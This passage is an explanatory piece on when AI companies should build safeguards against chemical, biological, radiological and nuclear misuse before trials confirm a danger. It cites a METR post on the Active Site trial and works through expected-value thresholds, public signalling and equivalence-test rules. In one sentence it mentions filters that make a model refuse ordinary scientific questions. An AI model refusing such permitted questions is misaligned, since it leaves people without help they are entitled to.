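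### Acting before the evidence is complete

Decision-makers often can't wait for a trial. In a post about lessons from the Active Site trial, METR (2026) distinguishes when AI companies need to start building a safeguard from when it has to work reliably. The recent filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts only after a trial has found a danger will be late. Starting early also leaves time to reduce false alarms, in which a model refuses an ordinary scientific question.

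The case for acting early can be strong even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a model gives novices serious help, but nothing otherwise. It's worth building if the chance of serious help is above 2%. A company that puts the chance at 5% should build it, even though the company thinks the safeguard will probably be unnecessary.

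An outsider who sees the company build the safeguard learns only that the company probably puts the chance above 2%, or that it wants to look careful. If a journalist reports the safeguard as proof that the model is dangerous, a forecaster may raise an estimate because of the report, even though there is no new evidence. To prevent this, the company can publish its probability next to its decision, along with the result that would make it remove the safeguard. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by treating the lack of a safeguard as a finding that the model is safe.

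METR also recommends thinking in advance about which results should trigger a safeguard. Trials can miss real effects, so this choice needs care. The post's example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find is a gain of 15 percentage points. If that were the true gain and the internet group again succeeded 6.6% of the time, a trial the size of Active Site's would fail to reach statistical significance about a quarter of the time. A company that acted only on a significant result would then add no safeguard. A safer rule, based on the equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, is to act unless the trial excludes the gain that would worry the company.

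Such a rule will sometimes tighten a model's safeguards unnecessarily. If customers use the model through the company's servers, the company can loosen the safeguards again after the next trial, but it has to apply the rule to an open-weight model before publishing it.
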